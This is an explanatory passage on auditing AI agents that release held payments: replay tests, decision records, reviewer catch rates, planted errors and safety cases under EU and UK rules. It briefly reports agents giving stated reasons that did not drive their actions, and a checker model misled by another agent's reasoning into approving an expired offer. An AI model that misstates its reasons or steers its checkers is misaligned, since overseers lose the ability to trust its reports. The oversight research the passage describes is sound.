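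### The IBM replay procedure

For such agents, the firm has to re-run whole cases and compare the runs. *Replayable Financial Agents*, by the IBM researcher Khatchadourian, sets out a procedure for this that the payment firm could apply as follows.

1. Fix the conditions. The firm records the case, model, prompt, tools, stopping rule and the settings it actually sent. It also decides whether the device lookup should return today's answer or the stored one. The stored answer is better for testing the agent, but the agent may ask something it didn't ask the first time, so the test needs a rule for requests with no stored answer. The firm resets the data between attempts, or the second attempt will find the payment already released.
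2. Keep every attempt. Each run gets its own identifier, and a retry doesn't overwrite the failure before it.
3. Compare decisions, sets of tools and sequences of tools separately. Two runs may use the same tools in a different order.
4. Inspect the cases that changed. An average can't show whether a difference mattered.

With fuller records, the firm can also compare what the agent sent to each tool. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) re-runs clinical agents five times on identical inputs. It distinguishes orders sent to a different destination from orders with different contents, because the two need different fixes.

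Khatchadourian illustrated the procedure with 2,957 existing runs of 12 configurations. Each configuration paired one model with one of two synthetic tasks. In the compliance task, an agent escalates, dismisses or investigates a transaction alert. In the data-operations task, it fixes, escalates or quarantines a faulty record. The table shows the share of cases on which every run agreed for five of the configurations.

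| Model and task | Runs per case | Decision | Set of tools | Sequence of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, data operations | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, data operations | 8 | 84% | 80% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, compliance | 3 | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, compliance | 8 | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, compliance | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Some differences in the sequence of tool calls are probably harmless. On the compliance task, Sonnet 4 always used the same tools for a given case and varied only their order or how often it called them. Other differences could matter a great deal. In one data-operations case, about a negative trade price, all three of Sonnet 4's runs ended in "quarantine", but only the first included a call to escalate the case to a person. A firm that relied on a person seeing such cases would miss the problem if it compared only the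 decisions.

In three compliance cases, GPT-OSS 20B called the same tools in the same order in all eight runs, but its decision changed between runs. A log of tool names would not have shown the change.

The two 84% scores in the table aren't comparable because they come from different numbers of runs. By the earlier formula, 0.9^k + 0.1^k, an agent that gives a different label one time in ten will give the same label throughout 73% of three-run tests but only about 43% of eight-run tests. GPT-OSS 20B gave the same label in all eight runs on 84% of cases, so it would have scored higher over three runs. Its three-run score would be about 94% if all its cases were equally unstable and had two possible labels.

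These results have serious limits. The models are now old, and each case was run only three times. The software also logged a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models but did not send them that setting, so the Claude runs used the provider's default, which may account for some of their variation.

The worst problem is in the parser, the code that extracts a decision from the model's text. When it found no permitted decision, it filled in the last label on the list, which was "investigate" for compliance and "quarantine" for data operations. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), a later study that reuses many of these runs, reports that Sonnet 4's most common decision was "quarantine" in 49 of the 50 data-operations cases. Some of the agreement may therefore have come from the parser, and nobody can tell how much because the records don't mark where it filled in a label.

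### Newer models, fuller records

*DFAH-Bench* also includes new runs with a parser that supplies no default labels. On 23 July 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each ran the same kinds of task three times, with 50 cases per task. Khatchadourian excluded cases with an invalid record, leaving 570 of the 600 runs. This time the score is the average share of runs that gave the most common result, so three runs that all differ score 33% rather than zero.

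| What has to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tool names, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tool names, arguments and results, in order | 51.5% | 45.0% |

Most of the apparent improvement in decision stability over Sonnet 4's 84% comes from the new scoring method. Sonnet 4 scored 94.3% across the two tasks by that method.

The scores in the last row are not far above the minimum of 33%. This is partly because an agent that escalates a case writes a free-text explanation, and any change in its wording counts as a difference. But some differences affected the information the agent retrieved. In one case, Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and always escalated. However, one run phrased a lookup differently and found no history, while the other two found a record of 50 earlier cases. If the payment firm stored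 only tool names, it would miss differences like this.

Two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5, repeated their decisions and tool calls exactly in every case with complete records. But they worked on a different task that required the same four lookups every time. The payment firm could also fix its lookups by always fetching the device log, the customer's details and past payments before the model starts. This would give the agent less freedom, but it needs little for those three lookups.

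### Missing calls and unreliable reasons

Agreement between records doesn't show that they are complete, because they can all lack the same thing. Khatchadourian took 48 runs in which two small models had repeated everything exactly, and deleted the first tool call from every record. The damaged records still agreed perfectly, even when he deleted every call. A check for the tools each case required flagged only half of the damaged records, because the other half came from cases that required no tools.

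Comparing each record with a separate log, written as each tool finished, flagged all of them. The payment firm can make the same comparison because the software that enforces the agent's limits handles every request and can keep its own log. That software should preferably run separately from the agent's recorder. In the experiment, the same process produced both logs, so a fault affecting both could have gone unnoticed.

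The agent's own account of its reasons is much weaker evidence than either log. Solozobov warns that a model may explain an action by citing rules that had no effect on what it did. If the agent writes that it checked the $500 limit, the firm still needs an entry from the limit-checking software to show that the check took place. Solozobov therefore wants every stated reason tied to evidence from ordinary software.

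A false reason can also mislead whoever checks the agent. In one of Khatchadourian's banking tests, a second model decided whether to allow an action on a referral offer that had already expired. It approved 18 of 20 requests when it could see the first agent's reasoning, but only 1 of 20 when the reasoning was removed. Another checking model blocked all 40 requests. The test covers a single chosen task, and removing the reasoning also shortened the input, so it doesn't establish why the approvals fell. The result is still a good argument for showing a checker the facts before the agent's reasons.

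The firm can test an agent's stated reason by re-running the case. If the agent's stated reason for releasing the $420 payment is that the customer confirmed it, an engineer can re-run the case 30 times with the customer's reply and 30 times without it. If the agent releases the payment about equally often either way, the reply probably made little difference. Re-runs test the current agent, so they are most useful soon after the decision, before the provider changes the model.

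### When several agents share a decision

Suppose the firm now splits the case among several agents instead of giving it all to one. A coordinating agent asks one agent about the device and another about the customer, then tells a third to release the payment. Solozobov identifies three breaks in such systems, each of which violates an assumption behind ordinary decision records.

| Break | In the $420 case | What helps | What remains |
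|---|---|---|---|
| The decision is spread over many steps | One agent finds the phone plausible, another finds little payment history, and the coordinator settles for that | A record of each step, linked to the step that requested it | Why the coordinator gave more weight to one finding than the other |
| The evidence is scattered | Each agent keeps its own log in its own format, and may discard its working notes | One case number in every log, and a check for missing pieces | Anything an agent never recorded |
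| Responsibility is unclear | The coordinator had the authority but didn't see how the device agent reached its view | A delegation record with the task, its limits, who authorised it and who produced which part | Who ought to answer for the result |

Shared identifiers are the best fix for the scattered evidence. If all three agents log the payment's case number, an investigator can collect the related entries, although putting them in order still requires the agents' clocks to agree. Delegation records help with responsibility by showing, for example, that the third agent had permission to release this payment and no other. They can't determine who is to blame, which Solozobov treats as a question for law and policy.

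The record is hardest to repair when a decision is spread across several agents. Linked records show who asked whom for what, but they don't capture the reasoning inside the model at each point. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but Solozobov points out that in systems like these no single log contains the complete decision.

Solozobov hasn't built or tested these repairs, and they depend on every agent cooperating. If the firm rents its device agent from another company, it can log what it sent and received but can't make that company reveal which constraints the agent checked. A firm that has a choice can avoid much of this trouble by using one agent or giving the separate jobs to ordinary software.

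### A trace isn't necessarily enough

An auditor may assume that a long, well-formatted trace contains the answers to the important questions. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests such rules of thumb on 64 constructed cases. Eight have complete records, and each of the other 56 has one of seven kinds of damage, such as a missing policy or two conflicting identities.

A rule that accepts any case with a trace wrongly accepted 48 of the 64 cases (75%), because their records lacked something necessary. A rule that accepts any case with a signed ledger or similar entry wrongly accepted 32. Two stricter rules, one of which required four kinds of document, accepted only the eight complete cases.

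Solozobov wrote both the rules that damage the records and the rules that label them, so the 75% figure follows from the design and does not measure how often real traces fall short. One kind of damage removes the trace itself, and the simple rule correctly rejects those cases. The other six leave a trace but spoil something else, so the rule had to be wrong in six of the eight conditions. A different mix of damage would give a different figure. Solozobov makes no claim about real systems, but the cases do show what a trace can lack, such as any evidence that somebody authorised the action.

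The benchmark's eight questions are more useful to the payment firm than its percentages. They ask:

- who acted
- on whose authority
- what action the agent requested and what happened
- which policy applied
- what the decision was based on
- which data and resources the agent touched
- which versions were running
- how strongly anyone can verify all this

### A decision record for one payment

A reader can use this record to answer the eight questions for the $420 payment. It also includes the agent's stated reason and the eventual outcome. The responses themselves are in the event log, and the record refers to them by number.

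| Field | Entry for this payment | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Case and run | Payment 20417, first run, 14 October 2026, 14:02:10 to 14:07:31 | Surrounding software |
| Who acted | Review agent, working alone; no member of staff involved | Surrounding software |
| Authority | Head of fraud operations allowed releases under $500, up to $5,000 a day, on 1 September | Permissions register |
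| Versions | Model's fixed identifier, prompt 31, tool code 12, and the temperature actually sent | Surrounding software |
| Why the payment was on hold | Under $500, account under 30 days old, new device: row 3 of table version 8 | Rule engine |
| Facts from records | Account 12 days old; device first seen at 14:01; no earlier payments; time of each lookup | Tools |
| Facts from the customer | Device: "customer says known", at 14:06:40 | Customer's reply, unverified |
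| Steps | Device log, customer details, past payments, confirmation message, release; events 1 to 14 | Event log |
| Action requested and result | Release $420; allowed and completed | Limit-checking software |
| Limits checked | Under $500: yes. Day's releases rose from $3,180 to $3,600 | Limit-checking software |
| Policy for the release | Version 4: a customer's claim is enough for payments under $500 | Policy store |
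| Agent's stated reason | "Customer confirmed the payment" | Agent, unverified |
| Completeness | Five tool calls in the agent's log and five in the tools' own log | Daily comparison |
| Integrity | Valid signature; timestamp from an outside authority | Signing service |
| Outcome | Cardholder reported fraud on 2 November | Disputes team |

With several agents, the record would also need a row for each delegated task, giving its limits and the agent that requested it.

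When the fraud report arrives, an investigator can see from this record that the agent stayed within its limits and that the policy allowed the release. The only evidence that the payment was genuine came from whoever had the phone. A better model might have been more suspicious of an account with no earlier payments, but under the policy the customer's word was enough. The firm should therefore start with the policy, and check how many of the other payments it released on the same kind of claim were fraudulent.

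## Checking whether human review can still catch errors

After the $420 fraud, the firm might decide to have staff check every payment before the agent releases it. A safety case could then cite this human review, but that wouldn't show that a reviewer would have stopped the fraudulent payment. The reviewer would have read that the customer had confirmed it, and might well have released it too.

A reviewer can catch an error in a case only if they see the case in time, have the information that reveals the error, can judge that information, and have the power to change the outcome.

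### Which condition fails first

The weakest condition depends on the design of the system.

| Design | What usually fails first | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Rule engine | Information | The reviewer sees the same few fields as the rule and so reaches the same answer |
| Hybrid system with a learned score | Judgement | Nobody can tell from one case whether a score of 0.72 is too low |
| Streaming system | Time | The decision takes a fraction of a second |
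| Language model applying a policy | Judgement | The model gives a plausible reason, and the reviewer may check the reason instead of the post |
| Agent | Power to change the outcome if it acts alone, information if it asks first | The money may already be gone, or the reviewer may see only what the agent looked up |

Michigan's benefit-fraud system shows how reviewers can lack the information they need to catch errors, even when decisions follow fixed rules. Even among the findings that went to an investigator, the state later reversed 44%. Those cases may have differed from the ones the computer decided alone, so the figure can't show how much the investigators helped. But an investigator who sees only a quarterly wage total has no better basis for a decision than the rule does.

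Reviewers may lack the practical power to change an outcome even when the screen has an "override" button. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that overriding the system must not hurt a reviewer's career when reviewers are judged by how many cases they close. If agreeing with the system takes one click and disagreeing takes ten minutes of paperwork, a reviewer with a daily target will learn to agree. The firm also has to decide what happens when nobody reviews a case in time. If held payments go through automatically after an hour, the share that gets reviewed will be smallest during the busiest hours.

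### How many reviewers the firm needs

Suppose a firm makes a million decisions a day and has people review 1% of them, spending 4 minutes on each. Those 10,000 reviews take about 667 hours. If each reviewer works 7 hours a day, the firm needs about 95 of them, before allowing for training or sick leave.

Four minutes is a realistic review time for a busy institution, but it may be too short for a careful check. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt-collection cases in Los Angeles in which the court can rule for the company that bought the debt because the borrower hasn't responded. They estimate that court attorneys spend an average of four minutes per case checking a file of about 55 pages against more than a dozen legal requirements. The study's research assistants took 14.1 minutes per file. At that pace,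 the firm would need 336 reviewers instead of 95.

Staffing plans also need to account for days with far more cases than average. With 100 reviewers, the firm can handle 10,500 cases a day, 500 more than usual. If an attack doubles the queue to 20,000 for one day, the team will have 9,500 cases left over and need 19 ordinary days to clear them.

More reviewers still can't catch an error that never reaches them. The share of all errors that review stops is

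share that reach the queue × share reviewed in time × share the reviewers recognise × share of corrections that take effect

At Ant International, the 0.5% of payments that the new model rated riskiest contained 29.8% of the known fraud. If a firm had staff review those payments, and they reached 90% of them in time, recognised 75% of the fraud in the payments they reached, and every correction took effect, review would stop about 20% of all known fraud. Doubling the staff could at most let them reach every payment in time, which would raise the fraud stopped to about 22%.

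### Before, afterwards or by sample

The firm can also choose when people look at a decision.

| When people review | What it can prevent | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision takes effect | The harm in each case they review | Harm in cases that nobody selected, and harm from the delay itself |
| Afterwards, for example on appeal | Harm that continues or that someone can undo | Losses that are already final |
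| By random sample | Repeats of a fault common enough to turn up in the sample | Harm in almost all the individual cases |

A US lender has 30 days to decide on an application, so it has time to review every doubtful one before deciding. A platform can restore a post it removed by mistake, but a post restored a week after an election has missed the audience it would have had before the vote. With instant bank transfers, a later review may find fraud too late to recover the money. For the same reason, the payment firm requires advance approval for agent actions that nobody can undo.

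Sampling works well for common faults but not for rare ones. By the 3/n formula for clean samples, the firm would need to review about 300,000 cases for a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects one decision in 100,000. At four minutes each, that would take 20,000 hours. Sampling is still essential for approvals, because wrongly approved payments never enter the queue of held payments.

### What people do with automated advice

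The third condition, judgement, is the hardest to assess from a description of the process. Experiments give some idea of what to expect.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest studies, which included lending professionals. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people in Italy and Germany, half in banking and half in human resources. Each made 12 choices between two applicants. About a third had no AI advice, a third had advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a model that used both. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned the last group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

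The warning made no visible difference. Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one. They didn't follow either very closely, choosing the applicant it graded higher only about 55% of the time, even when the two grades were far apart. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. They departed from it partly to suit their own preferences, such as Germans favouring German applicants.

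A lender therefore can't count every override as a corrected error. The experiment's stakes were a few euros, and the "borrowers" were people deciding how much to return in an economic game, so the size of these effects may not carry over to real loans. In follow-up interviews, the professionals asked for better guidance on when to override, which a lender could easily provide. The research centre's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

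How a system presents its advice can matter a great deal. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts on a simulated social network and choose the law each post broke. Two-thirds had AI help, which was right for one illegal post and deliberately wrong for another. Half of these people saw a single recommendation with a reason. The others saw arguments for and against several laws, and when the AI was meant to be wrong, the researchers gave the wrong law the stronger arguments.

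| Form of help | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Median time when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recommendation with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% | 204 seconds |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% | 236 seconds |

If these rates held in general, the single recommendation would give more correct answers overall only when the AI was right more than about 86% of the time. Many systems are that accurate, so a manager who looked only at total accuracy and speed might choose it. But a firm pays reviewers to catch the system's mistakes, and on those the single recommendation did worse by 28 percentage points. People were misled most when the AI named a law close to the right one. The participants weren't trained moderators, who might do better. The arguments for and against didn't improve the reasons people wrote for their reports, so a platform that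 has to explain its removals would need another way to improve its explanations.

A reviewer can also see the evidence without the AI's verdict. In a fact-checking experiment, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that this raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on claims the AI had judged correctly. On claims the AI had misjudged, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it. This was the only form of help that raised accuracy on the first group of claims without lowering it on the second. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people the model's answers on questions where the model was unsure. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right, but where it was wrong the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

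Despite these results, showing reviewers the AI's opinion can sometimes help. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that recommends whether a debt case meets each requirement and highlights the passages it relied on in the original files. They tested it with 66 law students, who reviewed 12 cases each. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 26% less time. They caught most of its wrong recommendations but followed some. The highlighted passages probably helped, because students could check a quoted payment date in seconds instead of searching 55 pages for it.

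For held payments, the firm could show reviewers the device log and payment history first, and reveal the agent's conclusion only after they have entered a view. It would need to test whether this makes reviewers miss more errors than it helps them catch. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), people checking AI-made video advertisements marked the product as wrong in 26% of scenes when the AI's findings were hidden and in 58% when they were visible. The first figure is an average of two reviewers and the second is a majority vote in an earlier round, so the two aren't strictly comparable. More importantly, the marks alone can't show whether the findings led people to real faults or imaginary ones.

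### Planting known errors

A tester who already knows the right answers can determine whether reviewers still catch errors. The usual statistic, the override rate, doesn't measure this, because it depends on both how often the system is wrong and how often reviewers notice.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions reviewed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong decisions among them | 125 | 1,000 |
| Wrong decisions overturned | 100 | 100 |
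| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong decisions left | 25 | 900 |

In daily operation the firm sees only the number of reviews and the override rate, which are the same for both teams.

In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, Worledge and colleagues found that the Los Angeles court had rejected none on the requirements they studied, an override rate of zero. Six of the requests had defects that should have ruled out a judgment. If the court had an even chance of catching each such defect, it would miss all six only one time in 64. In the trial, law students with no AI help rejected 8 of 11 cases with defects of this kind. They had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, so the court's low rate may be due more to its working conditions than to its staff's ability.

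The payment firm can measure its own reviewers in the following way.

1. It takes closed cases whose true outcome it knows and changes the identifying details. For some it also creates a specific error, such as an agent's note that calls the device known when the device log shows it as new.
2. It puts them in the ordinary queue in the ordinary format. The software must stop a decision on a planted case from moving money or contacting a customer.
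3. It also plants cases the system got right, to find out how often reviewers overturn good decisions.
4. It counts the results separately for each kind of error, and for quiet and busy hours.

If reviewers catch 45 of 60 planted errors, the catch rate is 75%, with a 95% interval from about 63% to 84%. The firm can then work out how many real errors the queue contains. Let e be the share of reviewed decisions that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the share of correct decisions that reviewers overturn. The override rate is

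o = e × c + (1 − e) × f, so e = (o − f)/(c − f)

If reviewers override 3% of all decisions, catch 75% of the wrong ones and overturn 1% of the correct ones, the error rate before review, e, is about 2.7%. Of 10,000 reviewed decisions, about 270 are wrong before review, and reviewers miss roughly 68 of those. They also turn about 97 correct decisions into errors, so they introduce more errors than they miss.

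The estimate is too optimistic if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, so the firm should include past errors that reviewers missed. Planting also makes errors more common, which may make reviewers more careful. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found that an AI model checking financial drafts checked more as the error rate rose, when it was told the true rate. The firm should therefore keep planted cases to a small part of the queue.

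The same experiment limited how many figures the AI reviewer could look up. It caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Each result comes from only 25 faulty drafts, and people may behave differently. But no reviewer can notice a false device entry without opening the device log. If the firm records which files its reviewers open, it can find cases where they could not have caught an error, without having to plant any.

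Staff should know that the tests exist. If the firm punishes individuals for missed errors, they can protect themselves by declining every doubtful case, which hurts honest customers. The planted good cases would reveal this.

### What the law and supervisors expect

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Its *Article 14* requires overseers to be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to override the output or stop the system. These requirements cover information and the power to change the outcome fairly well, but they are weaker on judgement, because a person can be aware of automation bias and still miss half the errors, and the article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

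Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. An event log may show that a person confirmed a refusal at 10:42, but the lender still needs its own record of what that person opened before confirming it.

Annex III of the Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. A lender's default model therefore falls under both articles, while the payment check doesn't, even though a wrongly blocked customer might be unable to pay the rent. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed these duties. They now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

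British supervisors have become more sceptical of case-by-case review. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, thought firms' overall accountability mattered more. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) show that members of an advisory group had warned in February that keeping a human in the loop might become harder as firms adopt agents. Computer Weekly reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, has called relying on a person for every agent action "unlikely to be realistic".

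The arithmetic supports Breeden. The agent made five tool calls in the $420 case. If a person took 30 seconds to approve each call, 10,000 such cases would need about 60 reviewers. Investigating those cases without the agent, at four minutes each, would need 95. Approving only the two calls that changed something would need 24, but reviewers would have little time to open the device log in 30 seconds.

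Accountability doesn't catch errors either, since a named manager can answer for a system that releases scams every day. But it gives that manager a strong reason to find out the catch rate, pay for enough reviewers, or lower the agent's limits when review doesn't work. The EU's approach of equipping the individual reviewer is still worthwhile for loans, where there are few enough cases and enough time. When an agent takes thousands of small actions an hour, the British officials have the better argument, provided the accountable manager has test results to act on.

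On 19 October 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *AI in financial services* (2026) to try to show firms how its existing rules apply to AI. It collects examples of good practice and areas for improvement from the FCA's supervision, contacts with industry and AI testing programmes. According to a Latham & Watkins briefing in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), the examples cover governance and accountability, operational resilience, and the treatment of customers, especially vulnerable ones. Latham & Watkins expects closer scrutiny and advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and be ready to prove that they meet the FCA's expectations. In *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle objects that the findings do little to clarify those expectations.

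The FCA's Mills Review, as summarised by the law firm HSF Kramer, has a more definite scale of five levels of autonomy, in which the person is successively an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver signs off key steps while the AI acts, and an observer reads a log of what it has done. When a firm moves staff from approving to observing, they can no longer stop the actions they review, so a catch rate measured while they were approvers no longer indicates how much harm they prevent.

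## Rewriting the safety case after each change

A catch rate for staff who approve actions doesn't apply once they only observe those actions. Other arguments in a safety case can also stop applying when the design changes. The table below shows whether each of the six arguments for the payment check holds for the part that each design adds. The existing arguments for the written rules around that part still apply.

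| Argument | Rule engine | Learned score | Streaming count | Language model with a written policy | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of the policy | Holds | Holds if the model is a small scorecard | Holds if the rule states when to read the count | Fails | Fails |
| Exhaustive checking | Holds | Fails | Holds if the count is correct | Fails | Fails |
| Re-running past decisions | Holds if the firm keeps inputs and versions | Holds if it also keeps feature values and the model | Holds if it keeps the values the check read | Holds if the firm controls the software and chips | Holds if the firm also stores every tool response |
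| Statistical testing | Holds if future payments resemble the sample | Holds on the same condition | Holds if a version outlasts the wait for outcomes | Holds if the provider doesn't change the model | Holds if model, prompt and tools stay fixed |
| Limited actions | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds if code allows only the listed answers | Holds if nothing bypasses the limits |
| Human review | Holds if reviewers have facts the rules lack | Holds if reviewers can tell when a score is wrong | Fails for payments that can't wait | Holds if reviewers read the text before the model's reason | Holds if approval comes before steps nobody can undo |

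Inspection already fails for a large tree ensemble, but everybody knows that they can't read that model. Inspection is more likely to mislead with a language model, because a prose policy is easier to read than a table of rules. Inspection works only if the text determines the decision, and here much of the decision depends on the model's weights. The firm can fall back on paired tests of edited policies and messages.

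Nobody can check the learned score exhaustively, because that would mean running 10^40 cases. The firm can still check every case in the rules around the score, and it can sometimes prove a single property of the model.

A firm that rents a language model can't control the server's software, chips or batches, so it can't guarantee that re-running a request will reproduce the original response. It can play back stored responses instead, but this is a weaker substitute.

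Statistical testing assumes that the tested version is the one in use. When a streaming system has weekly releases but outcomes take 60 days to observe, each version is replaced before its results are known. The firm can then argue only that the new version is not much worse than an older one with known results.

Once an agent has a shell, the safety case can't rely on the agent's actions being limited, because the firm no longer knows every way the agent could cause a given effect. If the firm can't remove the shell, it has to argue instead that it can recover from damage, using tested backups and a delay before deletions take effect. The safety case also can't rely on human review when a payment completes before anyone could look at it, so the firm is left with random checks afterwards.

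### How much evidence each design produces

These arguments all need evidence, and some designs produce much more of it than others. Solozobov compares four architectures and scores each by the share of six kinds of evidence it produces without extra tools. "Partial" means that the firm has to add something, such as more logging. "Hidden" means that the evidence exists inside the model but nothing exposes it, and "impossible" means that logging could not recover it.

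| Evidence | Rules | Rules plus a model | Model plus a human reviewer | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context: the data behind the decision | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Logic: what turned the data into a decision | Full | Full | Full | Hidden |
| Boundary: where one outcome gives way to another | Full | Full | Partial | Impossible |
| Quality: signs of how good the decision was | Full | Partial | Partial | Hidden |
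| Override: who or what intervened, and why | Full | Full | Partial | Impossible |
| Time: the order and integrity of the records | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Score | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

The hybrid system scores higher than the learned model on the boundary and override rows because it has explicit thresholds and escalation rules. A reviewer working with a model alone can intervene for reasons that nobody wrote down. Both systems get full marks for logic because a firm can store the weights and reproduce the score, but that doesn't mean anybody can inspect the logic.

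Both rows that separate the hybrid from the model are open to dispute. The payment check's threshold of 0.75 is explicit, but which payments reach it depends on a model as hard to interpret as any other. Marking the hybrid's boundary as partial would lower its score to 0.33. A firm could also require reviewers to choose their reasons from a fixed list. Under Solozobov's method, the list would probably count as an addition and the rating would stay at partial, but someone who gave it full marks would raise the model's score to 0.33 as well. Two changed ratings are enough for a tie, although he calculates that marking down the hybrid would reverse the order only after three.

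The 24 ratings are one researcher's judgement, and the scores also depend on how he counts partial evidence. Giving half marks for it changes them to 0.92, 0.75, 0.58 and 0.17. The order stays the same, but the hybrid's lead over the model halves. With the repairs Solozobov proposes, multi-agent systems would have four partial ratings out of six, and would score 0.33 with half marks but still zero without them. Adding better logs to a firm's agents therefore doesn't raise the stricter score.

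The comparison also leaves out many systems besides tightly constrained agents like the payment firm's. The learned-model class excludes models that keep learning, random steps in data preparation, and gaps in stored features. Streaming systems typically have these problems, so they have no separate score. Language models that apply a written policy have none either. The table is more useful as a list of evidence to add than as a ranking.

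### The assumptions that AI breaks

Agents also break four assumptions of conventional security, according to *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 50 papers, most of them on the security of AI agents.

| Assumption | How the payment firm's agent breaks it |
|---|---|
| The firm can specify acceptable behaviour in full before release | No table lists which held payments the agent should release |
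| Tests and analysis before release can rule out unsafe behaviour | A customer can write something that no test contained |
| Failures are exceptions | Some customers will deceive the agent, so the firm has to plan for it |
| Authority passes from one party to another in a stable way | The firm authorised the agent, but a thief's reply can influence how it uses that authority |

Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Component Testing* that simple component testing assumes a team can establish correctness before release, but an agent's behaviour can drift as its memory, model and surroundings change. Of the 262 papers they mapped, 105 were mainly about how agents behave and only 14 about whether evidence stays valid over time. Lee and colleagues found a similar gap in 112 studies of safety cases, of which 10% or fewer connected claims to monitoring after release. These counts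 cover published research, and firms' practice may differ.

The move to agents is only a partial break with the past. Michigan's fraud rules precisely specified the wrong thing, and Facebook changed Sigma's policies within minutes long before anyone used agents. Lee and colleagues accept that traditional safety cases already deal with probabilities, human operators and gradual drift. A bigger change is that an outside supplier may control the updates.

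### Keeping the case up to date

Lee and colleagues propose a safety case pattern for such systems whose top claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". To support this claim, the developer argues that the update followed a set procedure, that the new version shows no statistically significant decline on safety tests, and that live measurements stay within limits agreed beforehand.

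Requiring "no statistically significant decline" can let through an update that performs worse. Suppose the old version makes 30 errors on 3,000 test payments and the new one makes 39 on another 3,000. Errors have risen by 30%, but the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level, so the update passes. The firm should instead set the largest increase in errors it would accept and require enough tests to rule out a larger one.

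Small declines can also add up. If each weekly release is allowed to have a 10% higher error rate than the one before, errors could be 2.6 times as common after ten releases. Comparing each release with a fixed reference version as well as with its predecessor prevents this.

Lee and colleagues also describe a government pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of two human reviewers of tenders. The tenders had no certain right answers, so the claim was only that the new process was at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. In trials on 200 synthetic tenders, inconsistency was 2.8% with the AI and 3.0% between two people. If these are percentages of the 200 tenders, the difference is less than half a tender. Consistency is also weak evidence of quality, because two reviewers can agree on a bad decision. A claim that a new process is no worse than the old one is reassuring only if somebody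 has shown that the old one was acceptable.

A safety case can also include conditions for withdrawing it. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives each approval an expiry date, a list of conditions that would invalidate it, and monitoring to detect them. It treats every intervention as a new claim that needs its own evidence, even if meant to make the system safer. For example, if the payment firm adds a second reviewer, it can't assume that the catch rate will rise, because each reviewer may rely on the other to look carefully.

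Researchers disagree about how much old evidence can carry over. *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (2026) calls for tools that automatically show which claims a change affects and which evidence the team can reuse. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) is stricter and transfers no evidence from one deployment to another. It also notes that different kinds of evidence may not be independent. If the agent, the reviewer and the fraud sample all depend on the same faulty device log, their reassuring results may all contain the same error.

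It makes sense for the payment firm to reuse a result when it can trace exactly what that result depends on. The printout of the decision table qualifies, because a new prompt can't change it. But a new prompt can change how often the agent releases fraudulent payments, and nobody can tell from the wording by how much, so the firm should measure that rate again.

Safety evidence can become inadequate when a system's role changes, even if its software does not. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (2026) gives the example of a tool that moves from advising people to blocking releases. Similarly, an agent that is wrong about one payment in fifty might be a useful adviser, but the same error rate could be unacceptable once the agent moves money itself.

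Most of this work is still at the proposal stage. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) supports safety cases in which live evidence can strengthen, challenge or invalidate a claim, but it lists the rules for doing so among unsolved research problems.

### A small limit that carries most of the argument

Some researchers think much of this updating is avoidable. If a small piece of ordinary software limits what the agent can do, the firm can verify that software once and change the model as often as it likes.

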